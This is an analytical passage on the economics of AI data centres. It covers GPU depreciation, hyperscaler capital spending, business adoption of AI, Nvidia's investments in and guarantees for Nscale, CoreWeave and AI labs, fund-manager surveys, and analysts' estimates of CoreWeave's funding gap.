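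Hyperscalers have also reported shortages. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2025 that the company expected to be short of capacity until at least the middle of 2026. Soon afterwards its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the main problem was a shortage of electricity and finished buildings, and that Microsoft could end up with chips in storage that it couldn't plug in.

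Such statements leave out the price at which demand exceeds supply, and how much of the computing goes to outside customers rather than a company's own products and research. They also don't separate demand from ordinary businesses and demand from AI labs, which may pay with money raised from investors. A company can be short of computing this year but unwilling to commit to more for 2028. In summer 2026, when chips were still scarce, Microsoft gave up its plan to rent the first phase of Nscale's West Virginia campus.

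### How long a chip lasts

A neocloud that pays $30,000 for a chip records depreciation of $10,000 a year if it assumes a useful life of three years, or $5,000 a year if it assumes six.

The table assumes that a customer rents the chip every hour of the year and that power, space, staff and interest cost $6,000. The two rents are the midpoints of SemiAnalysis' one-year H100 ranges in October 2025 and March 2026.

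| | At $1.70 an hour | At $2.35 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rent | $14,900 | $20,600 |
| Cash left after other costs | $8,900 | $14,600 |
| Yearly profit, three-year life | –$1,100 | $4,600 |
| Yearly profit, six-year life | $3,900 | $9,600 |
| Time to earn back the $30,000 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years |

The assumed life of a chip changes the reported profit but not the cash. At the lower rent, whether the chip shows a profit or a loss depends on how long managers forecast it will last. If they choose six years and the chip is worthless after three, they must write off the remaining $15,000 at once, and the profits of the first three years will have been $5,000 a year too high. For 250,000 such chips, about as many as CoreWeave had at the end of 2024, profits would be overstated by $1.25 billion a year.

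Depreciation equaled 55% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first half of 2026. If all of that came from equipment with a six-year life, cutting the life to five years would raise depreciation by a fifth, an amount equal to 11% of revenue. That is more than the company's operating margin in its best recent quarter, which was 6%.

According to 정, the investor Michael Burry, known for betting on falling prices, claimed in 2025 that large technology companies were inflating their profits by assuming their chips would last too long. There are good reasons to expect chips to have short useful lives. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so where power is scarce, an owner may replace an old chip that still works. Chips also break. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) gives a failure rate of roughly 9% a year for data-centre GPUs. At that rate, 57% would still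 be working after six years if none were repaired or replaced.

Banks and investors are cautious too, valuing Nvidia's chips and the infrastructure around them at less than Nvidia does, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). Such equipment is awkward security for a loan, as McNulty explains. Under a $5 billion loan arranged in 2025, lenders to the AI company xAI can take over its cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis and rent it out if the company defaults. But the cluster's value depends on how well it is running, and on engineers who know its quirks and may leave.

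Renewals are the best evidence that chips have long useful lives, because they are actual transactions by customers who know the chips. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis found H100 customers renewing at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some contracts now run to 2028. Those chips had lost none of their rental value halfway through a six-year life. The A100 is a harder test because its design is six years old, but its rent also rose in 2026.

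But the renewal date seems to affect the price more than the chip's age does. A customer that signed a one-year H100 contract in late 2023 could have signed a new one in October 2025 for about 40% less. Renewal prices during a shortage are therefore weak evidence of what an old chip will earn when new ones are easy to find.

There is less evidence on resale. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that the marketplace, which Carmen Li also runs, had received requests for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of used chips. "Not every workload requires the newest generation of GPUs," Li said. The article gives no sale prices, so the requests show interest in old chips but not what they are worth.

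An owner will usually keep an old chip running as long as the rent covers its running costs. Electricity costs about 13 cents an hour per chip, assuming a price of $60 per megawatt-hour and the roughly two kilowatts per chip that Nscale planned for Loughton. Even with the cost of staff and space included, rents would have to fall very far before it made sense to switch the chips off. Six years is therefore a plausible working life, but a chip can run that long without earning back its purchase price. That risk is greatest for chips bought during a shortage, when equipment costs most.

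### How much capacity is on the way

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). These plans total up to $740 billion, compared with the $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reports for 2025. The total includes spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

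By late October, these four companies and Oracle had also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). This covers equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, so it is spread over a long period, and again some of it is unrelated to AI. The building programme has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

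The chips' useful life matters even more at this scale. If two-thirds of the $740 billion went on chips, as at Nscale's West Virginia campus, the four companies would have bought about $490 billion of chips in one year. That would add $82 billion to their yearly costs if spread over six years, or $163 billion if spread over three. Each further year of spending would add to those yearly costs.

However, money alone cannot produce capacity on time. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, expects the world's data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports the agency's view that growth is being slowed by grid connection delays and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins a processor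 to its memory. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and developers will not build them all.

Rising memory prices caused much of the squeeze in early 2026. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some neoclouds delayed or abandoned purchases because they no longer expected high enough returns. So rents jumped that spring both because demand was rising and because some companies had held back from adding supply.

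These limits may not ease at the same time. Nvidia has committed billions of dollars to buying chips and memory, but some of the buildings meant to house them are still only planned, according to *Wall Street May Have Lost $2.5 Trillion* (Duprey, 2026). If chips become plentiful while power stays scarce, an owner of a powered site could charge more for it even as the value of chips falls. A neocloud that had bought chips but was still waiting for a grid connection would hold chips that were losing value and lack the power to run them.

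### How a shortage can lead to a glut

Suppose customers want 100 units of computing and only 80 are running. Rents are high, and builders expect demand to grow by 50% a year, to 225 units in two years. A data centre takes about two years to build, so they start building 145 more units now. If demand grows by 30% a year instead, customers will want only 169 units when 225 are ready. A quarter of the capacity will stand empty, even though demand will have risen by 69% and no customer will have cancelled an order.

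Rents would probably fall a long way in that case. The builders have already paid for the chips, so each would rather accept a low rent than none. Customers who had held on to spare chips would give them up, which would add to the surplus.

High rents also encourage the hardware orders that produce the surplus. SemiAnalysis observes that neoclouds rush to order before prices rise further, which tightens supply and pushes prices up again. It thinks rents are more likely to keep rising than to fall. That may well be right for the next year or so, but the hardware ordered in the meantime adds to later capacity.

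The H100 rental market has already been through a milder version of this. H100s were scarce in 2023, and high rents drew in new suppliers. According to *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025), more than 300 providers were competing by December 2025, and hourly prices had dropped from a peak of $8 to between $2.85 and $3.50. Demand for AI kept growing, and on-demand H100s were sold out by February 2026, so the surplus was short-lived. Owners with two-year contracts might hardly have noticed it, but a neocloud with loans to refinance in autumn 2025 could have been in serious trouble.

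Investors rather than customers fund part of the demand. SemiAnalysis lists fundraising by Anthropic, OpenAI and smaller labs among the causes of the shortage, because labs spend much of the money on chips. This demand can stop when investors lose interest, even if the public uses AI more than ever.

### What businesses report

In the end, the labs and cloud companies need customers who pay for AI because they find it useful. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to US Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

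The bureau surveys about 1.2 million employers in rotating groups and asks each about its recent use of AI. Because the sample is large and covers ordinary firms, the survey is the best guide to how widely AI has spread. It is a poor measure of spending, because a bakery that writes its menus with a free chatbot counts as much as a bank that spends $50 million. The bureau also widened its question in late 2025, from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any part of the business, so comparisons with earlier years exaggerate the growth.

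Gallup surveys workers rather than firms. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, according to *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Only 16% said they used it daily, and daily users matter most for computing demand. The 53% figure is higher than the Census share partly because large firms, which employ many people, adopt AI more often, and partly because staff use tools that their employers have not bought.

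The consulting firm McKinsey surveys managers and other staff at companies around the world about their results with AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Respondents estimate the effect themselves, and a tiny gain counts as much as a huge one. The survey also misses benefits that don't raise profit, for example when competing firms all become more efficient and pass the savings on to customers.

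SemiAnalysis considers the debate over returns settled and writes that AI tools can be worth ten times what they cost. The McKinsey result does not disprove this for the heaviest users, but it shows that most companies cannot yet see a gain in their accounts. Many are presumably spending because they hope for a gain later. Such spending can keep growing for years, but it is the easiest to cut in a recession.

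### Software developers and consumers

Programmers are probably the most valuable customers so far. SemiAnalysis used billions of tokens in one week of spring 2026, at about $5 per million, or $5,000 per billion. It expected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write more than 20% of all daily commits (saved changes to software) by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis is not a typical customer because its business is studying AI, and the number of commits doesn't show how much customers pay.

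AI labs are heavy users of their own tools. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. This internal use takes up computing as customers' work does, but brings in no revenue unless the research leads to something people buy.

There are more consumers, but they pay much less. At $20 a month, the price of one OpenAI subscription plan, 100 million subscribers would bring in $24 billion a year, less than a twentieth of what the largest technology companies are spending on construction and equipment in 2026. Free users add to the cost of running models and bring in revenue only through advertising or purchases.

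### Whether paying use is growing fast enough

451 Research, a technology research firm owned by S&P Global, estimates that the GPU servers it expects manufacturers to ship will require more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity worldwide by the end of 2030. The estimate does not measure how much computing customers will buy.

Renting that much capacity would be very expensive. CoreWeave earned about $9 million per megawatt, annualised, in the third quarter of 2026, and Nscale's contracts imply about $13 million. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $118 billion a year, based on Anthropic's third quarter and the reported figure for OpenAI in November. The table shows how fast those sales would have to grow over four years to support both the existing and the new capacity. One column assumes one dollar of extra sales for each dollar of extra rent, and the other assumes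 two, which is close to Anthropic's recent ratio and leaves money for staff and other costs.

| Rent per megawatt | Yearly rent on 60 gigawatts | Yearly sales growth, $1 per dollar of rent | Yearly sales growth, $2 per dollar of rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million | $540 billion | 54% | 78% |
| $13 million | $780 billion | 66% | 94% |

The two labs need not fill all this capacity, so the calculation is too harsh in that respect. Google, Meta and Microsoft use chips for search, advertising and office software, and many other companies sell AI services. If those uses supported half of the new capacity, the required growth at $9 million per megawatt would be 35% to 54% a year. Consumers alone could not pay for the rest, because covering even half of the $540 billion would take more than a billion subscriptions at $20 a month.

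Sales have recently grown faster than any rate in the table, mainly because Anthropic's revenue rose 12-fold in a year. But OpenAI's revenue reportedly barely changed between September and November, and if growth at both companies stalled like that for a few months, even the lower rates would be in doubt. Growth of 50% or more a year also becomes harder to sustain as sales approach the size of whole industries' budgets.

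Paid use has grown fast enough to fill the capacity that opened in 2026, since rents rose even as new sites came online. Sites due in 2027 will probably find customers too, given how far demand exceeded supply. The evidence is much weaker for sites that open in 2028 or later, including Nscale's campus for Anthropic. Filling them will require several more years of very rapid growth in customers' spending, and three-quarters of American businesses do not yet use AI. Those businesses could buy enough computing to fill the new data centres, or they could need very little.

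## Money flowing between Nvidia, neoclouds and AI labs

Nvidia helps finance some of the companies that buy or rent its chips. Critics call this circular financing, in which a supplier funds or guarantees its own customers. If Nvidia's money produces orders that nobody would otherwise have placed, chip sales and data-centre contracts overstate demand.

### Following one dollar

If Nvidia buys $1 of new shares in a neocloud, and the neocloud spends that dollar on Nvidia chips, Nvidia records $1 of revenue. Its gross margin is about 75%, so the chips cost it roughly 25 cents and it reports a gross profit of 75 cents. It also owns shares that it values at $1, although its cash has fallen by only 25 cents.

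In effect, Nvidia has swapped chips for shares. The sale is real, because the neocloud owns the chips and can rent them out, but it doesn't show that anyone else was willing to pay for them. If the neocloud fails, Nvidia writes off the $1 stake and loses 25 cents overall. Nvidia's accounts show the profit first and the loss perhaps years later.

Borrowing magnifies the effect. The hypothetical neocloud borrows $4 for every $1 it raises from shareholders, so $1 from Nvidia could support $5 of spending. If two-thirds of that went on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would make a gross profit of about $2.50. It would come out ahead even if its stake in the neocloud became worthless, and lenders would bear most of the loss.

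This calculation assumes that the neocloud could not have raised the dollar elsewhere and that Nvidia had no other buyer for the chips. When chips are scarce, Nvidia usually has other buyers, and its investment mainly changes who gets the chips.

### Who bears the loss

| Support from Nvidia | When Nvidia pays | Who bears the loss if demand falls |
|---|---|---|
| Equity stake | At once | Nvidia and the other shareholders, before any lender |
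| Loan or convertible note | At once | Shareholders, then Nvidia and the other lenders |
| Guarantee | Only if the borrower or tenant defaults | Nvidia, up to a cap, in place of the lender or landlord |
| Promise to buy unsold capacity | Only if chips go unrented | Nvidia, which pays rent for chips that nobody else wants |

Suppose a customer abandons one of the invented neocloud's $1 billion halls on the day it opens, and the hall then sells for $500 million. The shareholders would lose their $200 million and the lenders would lose $300 million. If Nvidia had bought half the shares, it would lose $100 million. If it had instead guaranteed the whole loan, it would lose $300 million, despite having put in no money up front.

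### Nvidia's ties to Nscale

Nvidia took part in Nscale's Series B round, the SAFE that followed and the Series C round, but Nscale did not disclose how much Nvidia paid in its announcements of them. *British AI datacentre firm Nscale raises $2bn*, a short news summary, puts an earlier Nvidia commitment at about £500 million (roughly $675 million), which may cover some or all of those rounds. Nscale also gave Nvidia warrants, which are rights to buy shares on set terms. The warrants made Nvidia a holder of more than 5% of the company, but without votes, according to 杨 (2026) in *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%*.

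The convertible notes of September 2026 are larger. Nscale's first filing showed $1 billion from Nvidia, but Dina, citing Bloomberg, reports a total commitment of $2 billion. Half was apparently in the $2.36 billion of notes that closed in September. Nvidia was due to buy the other $1 billion, as notes or non-voting shares, on or around 16 November.

Neither company appears to have announced by early December that the November sale had closed. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive four days before the due date, but there is no report that Nvidia withdrew. The second $1 billion is therefore counted below as promised rather than paid.

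The two companies have also discussed a guarantee for Nscale's planned West Virginia data centre for Anthropic. The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project* reported the talks in late October, when the deal was unsigned. According to 龙's *英伟达出手背书新兴云厂商*, the guarantee would probably exceed $5 billion and would cover the building and its power supply, but not the chips. If Nscale missed its construction payments, Nvidia would make them, temporarily take over the site and help find a new owner or tenant.

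Such a guarantee should let Nscale borrow for the building at an investment-grade rating, but it would cover only about a sixth of the $30 billion or more that the site needs. Lenders financing the chips would have no such protection.

### Ties to CoreWeave

Nvidia has been CoreWeave's supplier, shareholder and customer. It supplied about $2 billion of the money CoreWeave raised from private share sales in the first half of 2026. Under an earlier $1.3 billion deal, it rented its own chips back from CoreWeave, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter article *AI*.

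In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed another order, initially worth $6.3 billion. Until April 2032, Nvidia must buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to other customers. Spread evenly over that period, the $6.3 billion is a little under $1 billion a year, or 6% to 7% of CoreWeave's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The order would help CoreWeave withstand the loss of a medium-sized customer, but not a general collapse in demand.

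Nvidia extended the idea in July 2026, when it began offering to rent back unused capacity from other neoclouds at a fixed rate (Gioino, 2026, *'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'*). It also joined a $500 billion financing platform with six institutional partners, under which it may provide up to $125 billion in future guarantees.

### Ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia instead. In late 2025, Nvidia also announced an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic, alongside a technical partnership.

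Nvidia's largest promise to either lab is a guarantee of OpenAI's rent at PORTS-Pike, a data-centre campus in Ohio that the developer SB Energy is building. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) describes talks in July over a $250 billion guarantee and another $350 billion of chip financing. The guarantee Nvidia signed in August is capped at $105 billion.

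Nvidia's guarantee covers land, power and buildings for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, explained in remarks quoted by Jon Peddie Research, a firm that follows the chip industry, that the guarantee takes effect in phases as data centres become ready for service. Nvidia expects the first phase in its 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028. Nvidia's exposure then falls as OpenAI pays rent. In return, the campus will use almost exclusively Nvidia equipment.

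Nvidia's risk is therefore that OpenAI takes finished buildings and later cannot afford them. Nvidia is not promising to pay if the buildings are never finished.

### Announced sums and money paid

| Recipient | Announced or promised | Known to have been paid |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale | $2 billion of notes or shares; an earlier pledge of about £500 million; guarantee of over $5 billion under discussion | About $1 billion in notes; earlier payments not public |
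| CoreWeave | Share purchases; purchase of unsold capacity, initially worth $6.3 billion | About $2 billion for shares in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Up to $10 billion | Not public |
| OpenAI | $30 billion investment; rent guarantee of up to $105 billion | Investment payments not public; nothing under the guarantee |

Nvidia had paid nothing under any guarantee by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The most it could owe was $118 billion, including the $105 billion for OpenAI.

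Headlines have used a larger total. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes Nvidia as "something of a central bank" for these companies. Parekh divides the total into up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments, and a little over $7 billion that Nvidia has invested, or agreed to invest, in AI cloud companies. So almost all of it is money Nvidia might have to pay later, and most of the guarantees support OpenAI's campus rather than neoclouds.

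Nvidia nevertheless spent $42.4 billion in cash on shares in the six months to 26 July, according to its accounts (Nvidia, 2026). The announced investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave add up to about $42 billion, but the cash-flow statement does not list recipients, so the match may be a coincidence.

### How much of Nscale's capital came from Nvidia

Nscale raised $1.1 billion in its Series B and $2 billion in its Series C. Nscale says the Series C includes the earlier $433 million SAFE. Its debt was $5.52 billion at the end of September. The total is about $8.6 billion, if the debt figure includes the $2.36 billion of convertible notes at face value.

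The right-hand column leaves out ordinary loans because their lenders usually have first claim on the data centres and chips. The remaining money is more exposed to losses.

| Nvidia money included | Share of all capital | Share excluding ordinary loans |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that closed in September ($1 billion) | 12% | 18% |
| Those notes and the earlier £500 million pledge | 19% | 31% |
| Both sets of notes, without the pledge | 21% | 31% |
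| Both sets of notes and the pledge | 28% | 41% |

The last two rows add the second $1 billion to both Nscale's total capital and Nvidia's share. The rows with the pledge assume that Nvidia paid all of it in the funding rounds. Dell, Nokia and the computer maker Lenovo have also invested undisclosed amounts, so the combined share from all suppliers is higher.

Nvidia had thus probably provided between an eighth and a fifth of Nscale's money by the end of September. That is a large share, but far too little to pay for the chips Nscale plans to buy. The chips for the first phase in West Virginia would cost an estimated $47 billion, or about $16 billion per building. Even if Nvidia paid everything in the table's last row, its money would buy only about a sixth of the chips for one building.

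If Nscale borrowed $30 billion for the Anthropic site, Nvidia's share of Nscale's capital would drop to about 7%. But with a $5 billion guarantee, Nvidia would carry the risk on about 19% of that capital. A supplier's share of a company's capital can therefore fall while the company still depends heavily on the supplier's support.

### Does supplier money inflate orders?

Critics claim that Nvidia's money creates orders. Defenders usually reply that the sums are small compared with its sales. That is true of the cash Nvidia has invested in neoclouds or agreed to invest, which totals about $7 billion. Its data-centre sales to customers other than hyperscalers were about $40 billion in the July quarter alone.

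The reply is weaker once the labs are included. Nvidia's equity purchases in the six months to July equalled 24% of its $177.8 billion revenue. Not all of that money came back as chip orders, since labs also spend on staff and other companies' chips, but 24% is too much to dismiss.

Nvidia also gives its customers credit by letting them pay later. Tunguz calculates that its average time to collect payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter. At that quarter's sales, 15 extra days amount to about $16 billion of short-term credit, more than twice what Nvidia has invested in neoclouds. A few large shipments near the end of the quarter could also raise the average, so one quarter's rise is weak evidence that Nvidia is giving customers longer to pay.

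Sales to hyperscalers are the best evidence that most orders do not depend on Nvidia's money. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of data-centre revenue in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). They have large profits from other businesses and do not need Nvidia's financing, although some of the chips they buy serve OpenAI and Anthropic.

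Tunguz worried that buyers who needed financing were driving growth, because hyperscalers' purchases grew only 13% in the July quarter while other customers' grew 25%. That pattern reversed in the October quarter, when sales to hyperscalers grew about 23% and sales to other customers about 19%.

### Do the orders prop up valuations?

Critics also argue that when a supplier funds its customers' orders, the customers look more valuable and can raise more money to order more chips. Nvidia's accounts offer some support for this. The company recorded $23.7 billion of gains on its shareholdings in the six months to July, a sixth of its pre-tax profit. Rising valuations of its customers therefore increased its reported profit and gave it more valuable shares to sell if it wanted cash for new investments.

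But prospective investors knew about Nvidia's stake in Nscale and still pushed for about half the price the company wanted. Firmus, an Australian data-centre operator, withdrew its IPO in October after seeking a valuation of $30 billion, even though Nvidia had agreed in June to back its purchase of server racks worth an estimated $15 billion. Investors in both cases seem to have discounted Nvidia's support, which they would not do if that support alone determined the price.

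Defenders add that Nvidia provides capital that neoclouds have trouble raising elsewhere. In its annual report, Nvidia warned that companies with less capital may struggle to finance large projects. A neocloud can have a creditworthy customer and still be unable to borrow cheaply, because lenders doubt that it will finish construction. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds have yielded about nine percentage points more than the loan it plans to back with customer contracts, a difference of $450 million a year on $5 billion of debt.

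The saving comes from moving risk to Nvidia. Joe Kaiser, who invests in AI infrastructure, told Gioino that lenders back CoreWeave projects because they know Nvidia has promised in writing to support the projects. The guarantee lets a sound project go ahead if lenders are too cautious, but if they have judged the risk correctly, it leads them to finance a data centre that should not be built.

Nvidia knows more about the demand for its chips than most banks do, which makes its judgement valuable. But it profits from selling the chips, so a project can be worthwhile for Nvidia even if it loses money for everyone else. Nvidia's willingness to guarantee a loan is therefore weaker evidence that a project is sound than a bank's willingness to lend without a guarantee.

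### Could one failure spread?

If OpenAI's revenue stopped growing and it could not pay its rent in Ohio, Nvidia would owe money under the guarantee, and its stake in OpenAI would lose value. CoreWeave might lose part of its income from OpenAI, which would reduce the value of Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave and could leave unsold capacity for Nvidia to buy. Chip orders would probably fall too. Nvidia would then face claims just as its other income dropped, a risk ordinary insurers try to avoid.

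Kress told analysts in August that "risk is limited", Parekh reports. She argued that Nvidia could send chips to other customers and that its commitments would not all fall due at once. Nvidia could readily redirect chips if one company failed while others were short of them, but it would struggle to do so in a glut, when few customers would want them.

Her second point is stronger. Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion in the October quarter, so even the full $118 billion is less than two quarters' income at that rate. Most of the guarantees run for 20 years and have not yet taken effect. Nvidia could probably absorb the failure of several neoclouds, although its income would be lower by then.

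The smaller companies are more vulnerable because they need Nvidia to keep supporting new projects. After Huang resigned, Kaiser warned of the danger if lenders decided that the "guarantee is not worth what it was worth a week ago". Nvidia's contracts had not changed, and Huang later returned. But The Information had reported that investors expected fewer deals without him, and that plans at Nscale and Firmus depended on Nvidia continuing to invest at the same pace, as Dina notes. Trouble can therefore spread from Nvidia to its customers as well as from them to Nvidia.

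The best defence is that most of the money comes from outside these circular deals. On its August results call, Nvidia (2026) put the capital spending of the five largest hyperscalers at nearly $800 billion in 2026. EconoTimes reports that Kress estimated the leading AI labs would account for about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year. Anthropic also collects billions of dollars a month from its own customers. One lab's failure would hurt Nvidia and could ruin some neoclouds, but it would not remove most of the demand for chips.

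### Telling supplier finance from invented demand

Supplier finance is common and often harmless. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and those buyers are still real customers. The risk in the deals among Nvidia, neoclouds and AI labs depends on whether customers outside that group eventually pay enough to cover the costs.

| Evidence | Harmless supplier finance | Invented demand |
|---|---|---|
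| Who uses the chips | Unrelated customers rent them at market rates | The supplier rents them back, or they sit idle |
| Where the rent comes from | Customers' sales | New investment from the supplier |
| Later borrowing | Lenders drop the guarantee once a site is running | Each new loan needs a larger guarantee |
| Payment times | Stable as sales grow | Steadily longer, with more unpaid bills |

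Nvidia's purchases of unsold capacity would be especially useful evidence of whether neoclouds overbuilt. Rents rose and many chips sold out in 2026, so neoclouds should have had little capacity left over. If Nvidia still had to buy a lot, some neoclouds must have built sites that customers did not want. A rise in Nvidia's cloud spending would not be enough to show this, because the company also rents computing for its own research. Nvidia's commitments for cloud services had reached $29 billion by July, according to the financial research firm Hudson Labs, but that total includes ordinary rentals and new revenue-sharing deals.

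Most of Nscale's contracts appear to reflect real demand by these tests, because Microsoft and Anthropic can pay the rent from their own sales. Nvidia's support mainly affects whether Nscale can build the sites and what interest rate it pays.

Nscale's contract with the robot developer Figure AI is more doubtful because Nscale is taking a stake in Figure as part of the deal, which makes it a supplier funding its own customer. If Figure pays its rent from robot sales, the stake will have been an ordinary investment. But if it pays with Nscale's money, that part of the contract total is not evidence of demand.

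## Judgements of investors, analysts and central banks, and earlier investment booms

Professional investors disagree about whether AI is heading for a crash. In October 2026, Bank of America asked fund managers whether they expected an AI bubble in 2027. About 45% did and 42% did not, according to 金融界's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site. The survey had 161 respondents, so the gap was about five people.

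### Fund managers' change of mood

Bank of America surveys fund managers every month, and its November results were much gloomier about AI.

| | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | 2–8 October | 6–12 November |
| Respondents | 161 | 169 |
| Money they manage | $453 billion | $461 billion |
| Net overweight in technology shares | 37% | 12% |
| Named an AI bubble as the top tail risk | 23% | 34% |
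| Cash as a share of assets | 3.9% | 3.6% |

A fund is overweight in technology if technology shares make up more of its holdings than of its benchmark index. 东方财富网's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) explains that the net figure is the percentage of managers who are overweight minus the percentage who are underweight. The fall from 37% to 12% was therefore in the net percentage of managers who were overweight, not in the share of their holdings invested in technology. It was the largest one-month drop since June 2006.

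A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do great damage. A manager can name an AI bubble as the top tail risk without believing that one exists, so the 34% is not comparable with October's 45%. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) reports that AI also came first in the survey's separate ranking of possible sources of market disruption.

The share of managers who named a bubble as the top risk may have risen partly because those who stopped naming bond yields had to choose another answer. In September and October, 31% to 33% of managers named a disorderly rise in bond yields as the top risk, but only 13% did in November, according to Коммерсантъ's *Bank of America* (2026).

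The questions about spending are more relevant to overbuilding. In November, 52% of managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to invest more, the lowest share since May 2020. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026), on the hedge-fund site HedgeCo, reports that Bank of America's strategists summed up the mood as "pause AI capex". However, total spending could still rise even if one hyperscaler cut its own.

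The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reports that 38% of managers said companies were spending too much on AI. The same percentage of managers named hyperscalers' bonds as the most likely source of a credit crisis, so the newspaper may have confused the two answers.

The November survey opened three days after the American midterm elections, which Коммерсантъ considers a major reason for the changed answers, and ran as the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive unfolded. A week after it closed, investors paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic's shares. Fund managers still held more technology shares than their benchmarks, and very little cash.

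Such surveys are good evidence of how investors feel and what they own, but not of how much computing customers will want in 2029, because most fund managers know no more about that than the companies have published. Their answers also changed more in five weeks than the outlook for 2029 could have.

### Can CoreWeave afford to deliver?

In November, an analyst quoted by Dina called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business", although the company had just raised its revenue forecast. Rothschild Redburn, a London broker, had advised clients in September to sell shares in CoreWeave and its rival Nebius. According to Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave and Nebius Just Got Sell Ratings*, the broker objected to the business model as well as the share price.

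Madison Rezaei, who covers CoreWeave at the research firm Bernstein, gave detailed reasons for similar doubts on 22 October. She estimated that CoreWeave still had to find $76 billion just to deliver what it had already sold. A day earlier, Gabriela Borges of Goldman Sachs, who recommends the shares, had put the gap at $23 billion. The figures in the table come from *CoreWeave融资缺口有多大？*, an article by 董 on a Chinese financial news site.

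| | Borges (Goldman Sachs) | Rezaei (Bernstein) |
|---|---|---|
| Money needed to deliver signed contracts | about $60 billion | $85 billion |
| Less loans already agreed | $10.6 billion | $9 billion |
| Less other sources of cash | $10.4 billion | – |
| Less payments from customers in advance | $15.7 billion | – |
| Still to find | about $23 billion | $76 billion |

Nearly half of the $53 billion difference comes from the first row, the cost of delivering the contracts. Most of the rest depends on whether customers will pay in advance. The two analysts disagree about finance and construction costs rather than demand, since neither assumes that customers will abandon their contracts.

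Rezaei doubted that customers would prepay a company whose bonds yielded more than 15%. Borges acknowledged that prepayments had fallen as a share of contracts over the previous six months, but she expected customers to become more willing to prepay if loans were harder to get, because they need the capacity. Later evidence supports her view. In November, CoreWeave said it would collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months, more than half of what she had assumed, though some of it may relate to newer contracts.

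Rezaei also objected that Goldman assumed new debt would cost 10% a year when CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 15%. CoreWeave's planned loan backed by customer contracts would cost far less, so her objection applies mainly to unsecured borrowing. But she was right that Goldman's estimate of other cash was optimistic. It included $2.2 billion from CoreWeave's planned sale of new shares at $64 each, well above the share price in early December.

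董 argues that Goldman's headline figure contradicts its own cash-flow forecast, in which CoreWeave's debt rises by $46.6 billion over 2027 and 2028. The two figures may measure different things, since a forecast for the whole company can include sites for customers that have not yet signed. But a lender needs to know the larger amount, because CoreWeave will have to repay all of it.

The invented neocloud became profitable as soon as it stopped adding halls, but Rezaei's most important argument is that CoreWeave could not do the same simply by refusing new customers. It would still have to build what existing customers had ordered and maintain or replace old equipment. Bernstein expects capital expenditure of $52.5 billion in 2027, or $43.5 billion if CoreWeave signs no new contracts. It also expects adjusted losses until at least 2029, so some of CoreWeave's early contracts would come up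 for renewal before the company had reported a yearly profit.

Nscale faces the same problem with less revenue. The two estimates of CoreWeave's funding gap are about 1.6 and 5.2 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, while the $30 billion or more that Nscale needs for Anthropic's data centre is about 45 times Nscale's. The Information made a similar criticism of Nscale's filing, arguing that its unbuilt data centres weakened the case for the $35 billion valuation it wanted. This criticism is mainly about whether Nscale can deliver, and it would apply even if Anthropic's demand were certain.

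### Interests and track records

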